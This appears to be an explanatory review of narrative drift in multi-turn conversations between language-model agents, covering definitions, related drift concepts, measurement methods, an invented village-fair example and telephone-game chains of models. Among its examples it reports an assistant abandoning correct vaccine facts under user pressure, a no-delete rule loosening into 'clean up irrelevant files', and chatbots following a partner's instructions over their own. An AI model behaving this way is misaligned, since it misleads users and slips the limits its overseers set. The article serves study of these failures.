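# Narrative drift in long interactions among language-model agents

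## What narrative drift means

Narrative drift is a gradual change in conversing AI agents' shared account of what has happened, who they are and what they are doing, when nothing in the conversation justifies the change. The agents run on large language models, programs that generate text piece by piece from the text they receive. Developers now let these agents exchange many messages to negotiate a purchase, argue about a policy or play characters in a story. Over a long exchange, an agent booking a room for a customer can begin to write like the hotel's staff, and two characters' memories of the same event can differ more with each retelling.

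### How two agents converse

An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and sometimes tools and a memory, which acts or converses over many turns. The developer writes the role and instructions in the system prompt, which the model reads before anything else. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), a Salesforce study of agents that mostly buy and sell, uses a system prompt that opens with an identity, such as a customer agent booking a hotel room, and adds the date and an order to maximise a score. The agent's instructions follow, along with a description of what earns points, which the agent must not reveal.

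The model keeps nothing between one reply and the next. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request for text as independent, so a developer who wants a conversation has to send the earlier messages again. The system prompt, past messages and any results from tools together form the context, and the model has only this and its training to work from. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows*, each reply becomes part of the input for the next turn and earlier turns stay in full, up to a limit that for some models reaches a million tokens (words or pieces of words).

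Each agent has its own context. In the hotel case, the customer agent writes a message and the software copies it into the hotel agent's context. The hotel agent's model reads its system prompt and the message, may look up free rooms with a tool, and writes an answer, which the software copies back. The agents exchange only these messages; tool results, scores and reasoning stay private. A turn is one message by one agent and the work that produced it. Shekkizhar and colleagues allowed up to ten calls to the model within a turn. They write m_t = π(s_t, m_{t−1}), meaning that the model π produces the message at turn t from the agent's private state s_t and its partner's last message. The private state includes the conversation so far, so an odd phrase from turn 3 is still part of the input at turn 12.

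In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (2024), each agent's conversation history labels its own lines "assistant" and its partner's lines "user", so the same line has opposite labels in the two histories. Each model therefore receives the other's output in the slot that normally holds a person's words.

Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that people steer a conversation all the time, often subtly, while two agents talking to each other have only their starting instructions and an untested assumption that they are aligned. If a booking agent started to praise an expensive room, a customer who wanted a cheap one would object. A hotel's agent may just reply, and its reply becomes input for the next message.

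In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) call a conversation between two instances of the same model self-play, and one between two different models mixed-play.

Many agents also have persistent memory, which consists of stored notes or logs that they reread in later sessions. In simulated story worlds, according to *Agentsensus* (2026), the usual design gives every character a private stream of memories and retrieves entries by how recent, important and relevant they are. An event with five witnesses is then stored as five separately worded copies, which diverge further as the agents paraphrase and reflect. The system offered tools for linking, revising and forgetting memories, but the agents never used them in tests with two models, so a bad entry tends to stay in memory.

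### A term without a settled definition

Researchers have used "narrative drift" to mean quite different things. In *The Storyteller in the Model*, Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) use the term for the way a chatbot's replies slide towards storytelling conventions, such as heroes, adversaries and rising tension, as a chat with a user goes on. They offer this as a hypothesis that fits their review of other studies. In *Temporal Narrative Monitoring in Dynamic Information Environments* (2026), the term covers changes of meaning in news and online storylines that persist from one time window to the next. Neither work is about agents talking to each other.

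The literature on agents uses its own, overlapping terms. Persona drift usually means a model's gradual departure from its assigned role, as in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026). *Nautilus Compass* (2026) extends the term to a coding assistant that forgets the user's rules or refers to agreements that nobody made. *Enactive Drift Regulation and the Emergence Machine* (2026) observes that "drift" rarely has a precise or unified meaning in machine learning and signal processing generally.

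In conversations between agents, narrative drift can be defined as a cumulative change in the shared account without any new information, instruction or acknowledged decision to explain it.

The shared account is what the agents jointly treat as true about events, roles and purpose in their messages and memories. The idea is modelled on common ground, a concept from the study of human conversation. Clark (2025), in the entry *Common Ground* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, defines it as the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that a group of people believe they share, and notes that each new utterance updates it. For two friends' plan to meet at the British Museum at noon to be common ground, each must take it that both of them believe in the plan. Whether language models have beliefs of that sort is disputed, so the definition of the shared account covers only what the agents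 write and store.

The word "cumulative" excludes noise from the definition. *Enactive Drift Regulation* distinguishes passing variation, which need not alter the underlying process, from a persistent or systematic change in that process. For example, an account has drifted if both agents keep using a wrong name and later build on it, but not if one agent gets the name wrong once and has it right in the next message.

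Three components of the account can change. The first is events and facts, which covers what happened, in what order, and what the agents agreed. The second is roles and characters. Changes here include persona drift and echoing, in which an agent drops its own role and speaks as its partner should. The third is theme and tone, which can shift towards an attractor, a kind of content or behaviour that conversations settle into from many different starting points. Each component can change without the others, so a check on facts alone will miss some cases.

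### Neighbouring kinds of drift

In reviewing earlier work, *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes context drift as the loss or corruption of relevant information in the active context. Its abstract uses the term more broadly, for a gradual divergence of a model's outputs from behaviour that fits the goal. Lost or corrupted information may cause narrative drift, but the account can also change while every old message is still in the context. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses the separate term *state drift* for when an agent acts on an outdated fact although the context contains the current one.

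*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. Goal drift can occur without narrative drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams in which one agent puts the objective of its own role, such as finding evidence, ahead of the overall task. That agent may remember everything correctly and still neglect the overall task because it keeps to its role too closely.

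*Know When To Stop* (2024) uses "semantic drift" to describe a single model giving correct facts early in a text and incorrect ones later, a pattern the study found in several versions of Llama 2. Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026) uses the same term for an agent's progressive deviation from the original intent of its task.

The oldest of these terms, language drift, comes from research in which agents learned to communicate by training together. It refers to the agents gradually adapting to each other and moving away from natural language. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) studied it with a translation game in which one agent translated French into English and another translated that English into German. Training rewarded only the German, which improved while the English got worse. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*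 (Brandizzi, 2023), a review of the field, reproduces an example from such research, a caption that begins "a old teaching black watching on the table table table". Language drift changes the models themselves through training, whereas narrative drift can happen in a single conversation between models that no longer learn, even when their English is flawless.

Constraint drift is the concept closest to narrative drift. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term for rules that weaken as they pass between agents, memories and tools. In its example, a coding agent has a rule against deleting anything outside one folder, but the rule comes back from memory as "clean up irrelevant files". If the agents then treat the looser wording as their original instruction, their shared account has drifted too.

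### What continuity would require

Defining drift requires some idea of what it means to stay the same. In *The Narrative Continuity Test*, Natangelo (2025) proposes five requirements for an AI system to remain the same conversation partner over time.

Situated memory means that the system retains important facts, places them correctly in time and recalls them when they matter. A user who mentions a food allergy in the first session should not have to repeat it when discussing meal plans in the fifth. Goal persistence means that the system keeps declared objectives until it completes or openly revises them. Autonomous self-correction means that the system notices its own contradictions and carries corrections forward. Stylistic and semantic stability means that the system keeps a recognisable register and gives a reason for any change of position. Persona and role continuity means that the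 system keeps its declared role, declines requests outside it and openly negotiates any change to it.

Natangelo holds that continuity exists only when a system meets all five, and that doing well on one does not count as partial success. That claim rests on an analogy with human identity. The framework sets no thresholds, so it can help identify a failure but not determine how large a failure must be to matter. It also concerns one assistant and one user, and does not cover what can go wrong between two agents. Each agent could be consistent with itself while their accounts are incompatible, or they could agree on something false.

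Natangelo's treatment of legitimate change does apply to narrative drift. Speakers constantly adapt to each other, and the framework allows this when the circumstances motivate the adaptation and the speaker signals it. The definition of narrative drift makes the same allowance with the words "acknowledged decision".

### Four hard cases

When two agents improvise a story, its facts should change, so a change alone isn't evidence of drift. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) therefore keep a record of what is currently true in the story. Each reply may add facts or cancel old ones, and an automatic checker looks for conflicts with the facts still in force. If a character finds the key and opens the door, "the door is locked" is removed from the record and the story has developed. If a character walks through the locked door without explanation, the reply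 conflicts with the record. A single conflict like this is a contradiction, and it becomes drift if later scenes assume the door was never locked. The benchmark doesn't track that later drift because it ends a run at the first confirmed conflict. Checking facts can also miss a loss of theme, since a detective story may turn into a meditation on the universe by small, consistent steps without contradicting any fact.

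A compromise is harder to judge. In the hotel negotiations of Shekkizhar and colleagues, a customer agent that agrees to pay more for a city view may be doing its job, because the better room can raise both sides' scores. The agents bargained and stated what they had agreed on, so this was not drift. In one of Natangelo's examples, by contrast, an assistant states at turn 5 that the evidence shows vaccines do not cause autism. At turn 8 the user voices the opposite belief, and the assistant replies that the user may be right and that there are debates, although no new evidence had come up. Many real exchanges fall between these two. A language model can produce a fluent reason for nearly any move, so a reason given in the transcript is weak proof of what caused the change. But a reader can check whether the agents named the old position, the new one and the grounds for moving. If they did,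 the change counts as a decision under the definition, even if it was a poor decision.

Correcting an error also changes the account, but the correction is not drift, because new information explains it. For example, one agent writes that a delivery came on Tuesday, the other finds Wednesday in the log, and both use Wednesday from then on. In factual work, the information must come from outside the agents' own invention, such as from a document, a tool result or an event. Otherwise the agents could justify any change by making something up. (In fiction, making things up is the task.) Corrections can also fail to last. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) points out that the mistaken message stays in the context after the correction and can still influence later replies. The paper concludes that drift may slow but cannot reverse until someone clears the context. That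 is a strong claim to infer from how context works, without measurements. Even without that claim, the mistaken message could lead the agents back to Tuesday. If that happens and nobody remarks on it, the return is drift.

Tone can also change while every fact stays the same. Rath gives the example of a financial analysis agent whose reports move, without instruction, from the language of risk to the language of opportunity. The example illustrates a category in a simulation study and does not report the behaviour of a deployed system, but such a shift would matter to an investor. Natangelo describes a neutral research assistant that becomes a motivational coach by the third session and a supportive friend by the fifth, and counts this as drift even if everything it asserts remains correct. The definition also covers such changes, because theme and tone are part of the account, but only where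 something fixed the tone to begin with. Two agents that chat more and more casually, with no instructions about style, have not drifted in this sense.

### Why drift needs a reference

Each of these verdicts depended on comparing the later conversation with a fixed reference: a ledger, an opening position, a delivery log, or an assigned role. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (2026) makes the general point that a baseline for drift requires comparison with a declared regime over time. A different reference can reverse the verdict. For example, Natangelo's research assistant has drifted far from its declared role but not at all from the facts.

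Comparing each message with the one before it gives another answer, but it can be misleading. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) defines "reasoning drift" this way, as the distance in meaning between an agent's output in one round and its output in the previous round. When that distance shrinks towards zero, the agent has become stable, but according to the paper, agents can become stable by converging on a shared false belief. Small changes can also add up, so a conversation may end far from where it started without a single large jump.

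Other studies measure drift against a reference set outside the conversation or at its start, and the choice of reference affects what counts as drift. Arike and colleagues compared an agent managing a stock portfolio with a run in which nothing pushed the agent off its goal. If the agent put 80 per cent of its budget into stocks that fit the goal in the undisturbed run and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. Rath takes the first 20 interactions as the norm, so a mistake present from the beginning would count as normal behaviour. Dongre and colleagues use the predictions of another model, GPT-4.1, given the original goal and the same history. They stress that GPT-4.1 is a point of comparison and not the truth.

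Ko and Geiping measure how much one model pulls another by comparing each model's last message in a mixed debate with its last message in self-play. This isolates the partner's influence well. But self-play conversations also move a good distance from their opening, so a model that ended where it would have with a copy of itself would show no displacement on this measure, however far the debate had moved from its first message.

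## How to track drift across a conversation history

To track drift, a researcher turns a transcript into a series of measurements and compares it with the series that a conversation without drift would produce. The five steps are choosing a reference, choosing a unit, extracting a signal, comparing the signal with a baseline, and validating the result against human readers' judgments.

### From transcript to measurement

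The researcher should write down the reference before reading the rest of the transcript, because someone who knows the ending may list only the facts that changed. The reference can be the system prompt, an instruction about style, or a numbered list of what the opening messages establish.

The unit is the stretch of conversation that gets one measurement, which can be a turn, a window of several turns or a whole session. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses rounds, each with one message from each of two chatbots, so its eight-round test conversations have sixteen turns. The unit also affects how common drift looks. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), a study of assistants in older adults' care, reports drift in 455 of 4,338 assistant turns, or about 10 per cent, but those turns were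 spread across 160 of the 449 sessions, or about 36 per cent. A session total also doesn't show when drift happened. In one type of check-in, the share of drifting turns peaked at 30 per cent between 70 and 80 per cent of the way through the session.

Windows smooth out the noise of single messages, but a short window misses long-range connections. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) released 27,218 messages from ten people's conversations with an AI companion. Only 3.4 per cent of the people's messages depended on something from earlier, and the earlier message was typically more than 2,000 messages back. A search of just the most recent messages found the needed one 95.9 per cent of the time overall, but 2.2 per cent of the time when it was far back, so an average over all turns would hide the search's failure on long-range connections.

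The signal is what the researcher measures in each unit, such as a distance, a count or a score. It means little without a baseline, the value it takes when there is no drift. Conversation length is an obvious alternative explanation to rule out. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), agents scored 0.469 on tasks in which the user's request changed along the way. They scored 0.734 in conversations with the same number of turns in which the user gave the final request at the start and afterwards only confirmed it. That was close to the 0.778 they scored when the request came in a single message, so length explained little of the loss.

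In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) controlled for length in another way. They studied whether long coding sessions change how a model presents itself, using meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure as a comparison. The model departed further from its usual assistant manner after the real session than after the filler. But shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work had a comparable effect, so the researchers do not attribute the change to any one session's history. They could have made that mistake if they had compared the real session only with filler.

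The baseline should also match the task, because rapid change may be normal in a debate. In *Large Language Model Discourse Dynamics*, Chaiyakul, Rosen and Dale had pairs of agents debate, explain or reach a decision on 30 topics, using GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In Gemini's conversations about sport, content shifted fastest in debates, then in explanations, and slowest in attempts at consensus. The average for each task covers only six conversations, so this ordering is tentative. Over all of Gemini's conversations, though, a simple classifier could identify the task from the pattern of similarities 63 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance.

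Drift is also harder to track in conversations between agents, because each agent's partner is changing too. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, object that studies of two models in conversation don't separate the effect of length from the effect of the partner. In their own tests of seven models, they drew the user's messages from a fixed pool and compared each persona with the same model without one. That design isolates the effect of length but removes the interaction that matters for narrative drift. A study of agents would need runs with a live partner as well as runs with scripted lines.

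To validate automatic scores, people label a sample of the transcript without seeing those scores. Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found a kappa of 0.65 between their automatic judge and one author, who rated 250 items. A single rater's labels can't show whether people would agree with each other. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), coders using the same scheme counted between 6 and 17 of 17 replies as identifying with the agent's persona. The counts varied because agents often claimed the persona and also named the underlying model. A stricter scheme excluded such replies, which left none to count in either of the groups to be compared.

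### An invented example: the village fair

Suppose two agents plan a village fair over ten turns. The opening message establishes five facts: the date is 14 June, the location is the green, the budget is 500, there will be no fireworks, and Ana is in charge. At turn 4, one agent adds lights to the plan and writes that the budget is 800, although nobody has granted more money. At turn 6, an agent says it has ordered fireworks. Neither agent remarks on these changes, and from turn 8 they only exchange thanks.

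The table lists the main words of each message, leaving out small words such as "the", "is" and "no", which word-counting software often discards. A fact counts as retained until a message contradicts it. The similarity between two messages is the number of main words they share, divided by the square root of the product of the number of main words in each. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists that share no words.

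| Turn | Main words | Facts retained | Similarity to previous turn | Similarity to opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fair, 14, June, green, budget, 500, fireworks, Ana, charge | 5/5 | – | 1.00 |
| 2 | fair, 14, June, Ana, booked, green | 5/5 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 3 | budget, 500, covers, tents, band, fair | 5/5 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 4 | budget, 800, covers, tents, band, lights, fair | 4/5 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
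| 5 | band, play, fair, ten | 4/5 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 6 | band, ten, fireworks, ordered, close, fair | 3/5 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| 7 | fair, ready, Ana, print, posters, 14, June | 3/5 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 8 | thank, wonderful, work | 3/5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 9 | thank, wonderful | 3/5 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| 10 | wonderful, team, thank | 3/5 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Comparing each turn with the previous one misses the first contradiction, at turn 4. Turns 3 and 4 are both about what the budget covers and differ mainly in one number, so their similarity is 0.77, the highest value before the thanks begin. The second contradiction, the order for fireworks, is also similar to the message before it, about the band, at 0.61. The low values before turn 8 fall on turns 3 and 7, where an agent moves on to the next item without introducing a new contradiction. A detector that flagged sharp differences between adjacent messages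 would flag these harmless turns and miss both contradictions.

Similarity to the opening tracks the facts no better. It rises at turn 6 because the word "fireworks" appears both in the ban and in the order that breaks it. At turn 7, with two facts already lost, it is 0.50, higher than at turn 3, when all five were intact. It falls to zero at turn 8 and stays there, although the fact count remains at 3/5. The drop reflects a real change of topic, but that change may only be a polite ending to a finished plan.

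### Distances between texts

Most studies compute distance from embeddings instead of shared words. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. The distance between two texts with embeddings u and v is usually 1 − cos(u, v), where cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|). The word-overlap formula in the example is the same calculation with a 1 for each word present and a 0 for each word absent. Embeddings can capture paraphrase, so "the event" and "the fair" no longer count as unrelated. The basic problem with the budget remains, because two sentences that differ only in a number are usually close in meaning as well as in wording.

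Distance from the opening is useful for detecting slow changes of theme, even when each step is small. Distance between adjacent turns is useful for detecting sudden breaks, and can reveal repetition if it stays near zero. Chaiyakul and colleagues extend the comparison to pairs of turns up to 20 apart. Plotting difference against separation can then show how quickly the content changes and how many turns pass before speakers return to earlier material. These distances don't show direction, so two conversations can be equally far from their openings and have nothing in common. Finding out whether conversations are heading for the same attractor takes a further step, such as a regression that estimates where the texts would settle.

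Comparing an agent's answers to a fixed question avoids some false alarms from changes of topic. In *SPASM* (2026), an agent answers questions about its concerns, emotions and motivation before the conversation and again during it. Drift at turn t is the cosine distance between the embeddings of the original answer and the answer at that turn. The area under the curve of these distances measures drift over the whole conversation. Two agents that had moved from discussing budgets to exchanging thanks could still score low on such a test if their answers about the fair stayed the same.

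The wording of the reference descriptions can matter as much as the conversation. *Nautilus Compass* checks a coding assistant for drift by matching prompts against short descriptions of good and bad behaviour. When the developers rewrote these descriptions from maxims into full first-person sentences about concrete actions, and changed nothing else, the detector's score rose from 0.51 to 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers using the original wording could have concluded that the method was useless.

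If a model's weights are open, researchers can also measure drift using the model's internal activity. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) averages this activity while the model writes a reply and projects the result onto a direction associated with its default assistant persona. In Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the projections moved away from the assistant persona in conversations about therapy and about the philosophy of AI. The method can detect a change of persona without relying on a judge's reading of the text, but it can't settle factual details, such as whether a budget is 500 or 800.

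### Counts of words and topics

Counting features of the text takes little compute and is easy to inspect. Ding and colleagues counted phrases that hedge, such as "as an AI", and phrases that express a preference, such as "I love". They also recorded long dashes, paragraph breaks, the length of each reply, and whether it committed to a named choice. Asked for a favourite programming language, a model might disclaim any preference after filler text but choose Python after a long coding session. The counts can distinguish those replies without an LLM judge, and in this study they showed the same broad shift as a judge did.

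For some instructions, a simple calculation is enough to measure adherence. Li and colleagues told one chatbot to reply only in French and used a language detector to compute the probability that each answer was French. They wrote a similar check for each of 100 system prompts. In LLaMA2-chat-70B, an older model, adherence fell over eight rounds, and the chatbot gradually began following its partner's instruction as well.

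Topic counts work similarly. A researcher assigns each message to a topic and plots each topic's share of the messages over time. For the village agents, the plot would show a shift from planning to gratitude at turn 8. Both kinds of count miss contradictions that use the expected vocabulary. An agent that orders fireworks and an agent that bans them are on the same topic, and the counts discard "no", the only word that distinguishes their messages.

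### A list of facts and the first contradiction

A ledger of facts and commitments targets contradictions directly. Each entry has a statement, the turn that established it and the agent that wrote it. The checker compares every later message with every entry and records whether the message supports the entry, contradicts it, openly revises it or doesn't affect it. If a message openly revises an entry and gives a reason, the ledger is updated, as in the story benchmark of Ma and colleagues. If the message at turn 4 had reported a grant of 300 from the village council, the entry would have become 800 and the score would have stayed at 5/5.

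If a conversation begins with n facts and k of them still hold at turn t, retention is R_t = k/n. The first contradiction occurs at the earliest turn where R_t falls below 1. Retention shows how much has been lost by a given turn and can rise again after a correction, while the turn of the first contradiction shows when the account stopped being reliable. Across many runs, plotting the share with no contradiction yet at each turn gives a survival curve.

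Both numbers depend on the ledger's size and detail. A ledger with fifty entries gives the agents more chances to fail early than one with five, so results from two studies are comparable only if their ledgers are similar in both respects. Every entry also has equal weight, although a doubled budget may matter more than a changed poster. When the agents stop mentioning a fact, the ledger can't show whether they still rely on it. The village agents do not mention the green after turn 2, and the ledger counts the place as retained, although later plans might assume another one. Finally, a ledger of opening facts misses changes of tone and later inventions that don't contradict those facts.

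On long transcripts, a language model usually builds the ledger. Behnam and colleagues had models extract claims about each person, along with the supporting messages, and then challenge those claims. This process discarded more than a third of them. An unchecked ledger could therefore contain many claims that nobody established, and an agent could contradict them without making an error. When agents have separate memories, a column for each agent also helps, since one can keep using a figure of 500 while the other plans with 800.

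### Questions put to the agents

A researcher can find out what an agent would answer by asking it, but a question inserted into the conversation becomes part of the context and may itself correct or cause drift. Ding and colleagues therefore copied the context at a chosen point, put the question to the copy and threw the copy away. They did this at 12 positions in a session of 1,242 turns, while the original stayed as it was. At each position they computed the gap

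Δ = (mean score after filler) − (mean score after the real session),

where a score of 3 means a fully assistant-like answer and 0 a drifted one. A positive gap indicates drift. Across 23 models, 17 showed a gap of at least 0.30. In many cases it was already present at the earliest position, which a test at the end of the session alone would have mistaken for slow decline.

Li and colleagues used a similar method with two chatbots. After the conversation ended, they went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question and had the model answer again. For the village fair, a researcher could take a copy of each agent at every turn and ask it separately, "What is the budget?" If both answered 800, that would confirm that both agents' versions of events included the error. A single slip in a message would not be enough to show this.

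Researchers often use personality questionnaires to track drift in personas. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had each model play one of eight fictional characters and complete a Big Five inventory, which scores openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, at ten points in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The scores moved away from the character's known traits and towards those of the same model with no persona. A falling score for role-playing would not have shown what the models were drifting towards.

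Stable questionnaire answers don't guarantee stable behavior. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) measured personality changes in 100 personas after life events and found the pattern reproducible across eight models. It separately compared those changes with the personas' choices in concrete scenarios. An agent's description of its own history is even weaker evidence. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) audited Lita, a companion agent that ran for a month in a workplace chat and kept a first-person narrative of how it was changing. Two of Lita's three memory layers had never merged new observations into old ones, because the software looked for spaces between words and the Japanese entries had none. An auditor could establish this fault from the system's records, but a questionnaire would have collected only Lita's account of itself.

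### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or classifies parts of a transcript according to written criteria. It can assess things that are hard to count, such as whether a reply fits a character or whether a reason justifies a change of plan. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had a judge rate each reply from 1 to 5 for the character's knowledge, style and staying in character. All three ratings fell as the dialogues went on, and fell further when users set practical tasks than when users interviewed the character.

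The judge's instructions have to define drift. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) offers a useful example. Its judge checks whether an assistant still respects a preference the user stated earlier, and its prompt says not to penalise a revision if the dialogue clearly establishes a lasting change. The researchers calibrated the judge on separate examples that included ambiguous cases and social pressure. When the judge compared two replies, they randomised the order because judges can favour a reply for its position.

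The judge also needs the ledger or the full history to find the contradiction in the village plan. On its own, the budget of 800 at turn 4 looks reasonable, and the thanks at turn 9 look friendly and coherent. The judge should not receive the expected result, so Ding and colleagues did not tell theirs whether an answer came after a real session or after filler.

Judges can also disagree. When Ding and colleagues compared judges, the correlation between their scores was 0.75 but the kappa was 0.42, so the judges ranked the answers similarly but often gave them different scores. Such scores are therefore better for comparing conditions than for measuring an absolute rate of drift, and changing the judge halfway through a study could by itself produce an apparent shift.

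### When the instruments disagree

The same dialogues can support different conclusions about drift, depending on what is measured. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues rated ordinary replies, the persona eroded more in practical tasks than in interviews. When they tested answers to questions about the character's background and expertise, quality declined in both settings, with no significant difference between them. Ding and colleagues found that the same long coding sessions could have opposite effects. Models that had drifted in manner made more accurate tool calls when they continued the task, probably because they still had its details in context. In plain chat, the same contexts led them to break format rules and write much longer replies. The agent's manner, knowledge of the task and obedience to format changed separately, so whether it had drifted depends on which of these is measured.

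ANCHOR, a 2026 audit of AI companions by Behnam and colleagues, tests whether a companion stays consistent across 2,008 conversations, 27 personas and three memory set-ups. It reports a trajectory accuracy of 44.4 per cent, while recall of the user's state was near chance with every set-up. Measuring a companion's consistency therefore does not show how much it knows about its user. ANCHOR covers companions talking with a user, so its figures do not carry over to two agents planning or negotiating.

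The user's side of the dialogue in ANCHOR needs the same scrutiny. Behnam and colleagues class ANCHOR with benchmarks built on generated dialogue rather than real conversations. They criticise such benchmarks because the designers usually write the dialogue around the memory being tested, so nearly every message depends on earlier conversation. Few messages did in the real conversations that Behnam and colleagues studied.

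Simulated users can also change the result through their own behaviour. *CompanionSafe* (2026) tested three companion models for safety failures, with four different models playing the user. The failure rate was 5.13 per cent when GPT-4o mini played the user and 18.65 per cent when Gemini 3.8 Flash did. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), simulated users without a persona stopped after the assistant's first reply in 60 per cent of conversations, compared with 7 per cent for users with one. Conversations with personas were longer and scored slightly higher, and within each model the personas that lengthened conversations most tended to raise scores most. Any study of drift by turn number has to account for this, because conversations that reach turn 20 may have had a different kind of user from those that ended at turn 2.

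### The Intent Drift Score

*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, a paper for a NeurIPS workshop on multi-turn conversations, proposes the Intent Drift Score, which measures how far an agent's whole course of action has moved from what the user intended, even if each step looks correct. The score combines semantic, structural and temporal signals, and its computing time grows linearly with the length of the conversation. The paper reports a correlation above 0.82 with human ratings, and earlier detection than graph-based diagnostics or the word-overlap measures BLEU and ROUGE.

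BLEU and ROUGE are easy baselines to beat, because word overlap missed both contradictions in the village fair. A ledger or an LLM judge would be harder to beat. The Intent Drift Score is also "prefix-monotone", meaning that it cannot fall as the conversation gets longer. This makes it useful as an alarm, because later good behaviour cannot cancel a warning, but less useful as a history, because it cannot show recovery. If the village agents noticed their mistake at turn 5 and returned to a budget of 500, retention would go back to 5/5, but the Intent Drift Score could not come down.

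Combining signals also hides which one changed. A high score might reflect a lost fact, a disordered plan or a change of subject, and each needs a different response. The correlation with human ratings doesn't solve this, since people can agree that a conversation went wrong without agreeing on where. The score also compares the conversation with the user's intention. Two agents could serve that intention well while their accounts of past events diverged, or they could keep a consistent account of a plan the user didn't want.

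*Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) uses a simpler measure of intent. At each turn, the model under test describes the user's intent, and the benchmark compares the embedding of that description with the embedding of the true intent. It also checks whether the descriptions move closer to the user's final goal over time, so it can detect improvement as well as decline. The researchers had to collect the descriptions separately from the replies because a combined prompt let the scoring criteria influence how the model talked.

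*TRACE Score*, a developer's post on the Hugging Face forum, describes a metric with five components: retention of facts, self-contradiction, retention of corrections, coherence of topic and stability of confidence. The developer reports that a conversation in which the model ignored every correction scored 0.61 on this metric and 0.84 on BERTScore, which compares texts through embeddings of their words. The evidence is limited, since it comes from a forum post and covers 102 conversations with one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Still, the separate components help with diagnosis. In the village fair example, retention of facts and coherence of topic would fall at different turns, which an overall score would not show clearly.

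## Stories passed along chains of models

In a transmission chain, each agent receives a text from the previous one, reworks it and passes it on, as in the children's game of telephone. The design suits the study of drift because each version can be compared with the same opening text.

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method with human participants in 1932 and called it serial reproduction. A single retelling may be only slightly biased, but a chain repeats the bias at every link until it becomes visible. Researchers in cultural attraction theory, which grew out of anthropology in the 1980s, use such chains to look for attractors, the forms that retellings tend toward. For example, if people slightly shorten long stories and pad out short ones, all the stories end up at a similar length, although nobody was aiming for it.

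### The telephone game with language models

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, adapted the method to language models. They used 20 texts written by people: ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments. The first agent in a chain received one of these texts and an instruction. Each later agent received only the same instruction and the previous agent's output. Each chain ran for 50 steps, or generations. Combining the 20 texts with three instructions, five random seeds and six models gave 1,800 chains. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, all now well behind newer models.

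The three instructions were to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new, original text inspired by it, and to continue it. At every generation, software scored the text's toxicity from 0 to 1 and its positivity from −1 to 1, and measured its difficulty in years of schooling and its length in characters.

One chain began with an angry comment from a Vietnam veteran ending his friendship with someone who had called him a liar and sneered at his combat experience. After 50 rounds of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, the veteran was still ending the friendship for the same reasons, but in the measured tone of a formal complaint. The comment became a short essay on authentic relationships when the instruction was "take inspiration", and a farewell to a dead friend when it was "continue".

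Only the rephrasing chains clearly show drift as defined here, because those agents were told to preserve the meaning and the tone still changed. The other agents were told to write something new. In the "continue" chains, each agent wrote only its own continuation, so the text no longer included the original comment after the first step.

### Estimating an attractor

To find out whether texts were heading for the same place, Perez and colleagues compared each property at the start of a chain with its value after 50 generations. For every combination of model, instruction and property they had 100 chains, and they fitted a straight line through them:

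final = I + s × initial,

where I is the intercept and s the slope. A slope near 1 means that differences between the initial texts survive, and a slope near 0 means that the initial text makes little difference to the result.

If each final text started another chain of 50 generations that followed the same line, the values could settle only at the point x that the line maps onto itself. Solving x = I + s × x gives x = I/(1 − s), which the paper takes as the attractor's position. Each further chain multiplies the distance from this point by s, so the values converge if s is between −1 and 1. The paper defines the attractor's strength as 1 − s.

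Take the invented values s = 0.2 and I = 0.4 for a property scored from 0 to 1. The fixed point is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and the strength is 0.8. Two texts that start at opposite ends of the scale approach the fixed point like this:

| Chains of 50 generations completed | Text starting at 0 | Text starting at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.480 | 0.520 |
| 3 | 0.496 | 0.504 |

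Only the first of these chains corresponds to one the researchers ran, and the later rows are extrapolations. As a check, they estimated the attractors from the first ten generations and compared the predictions with the texts at generation 50. Judging by eye, they found the match good.

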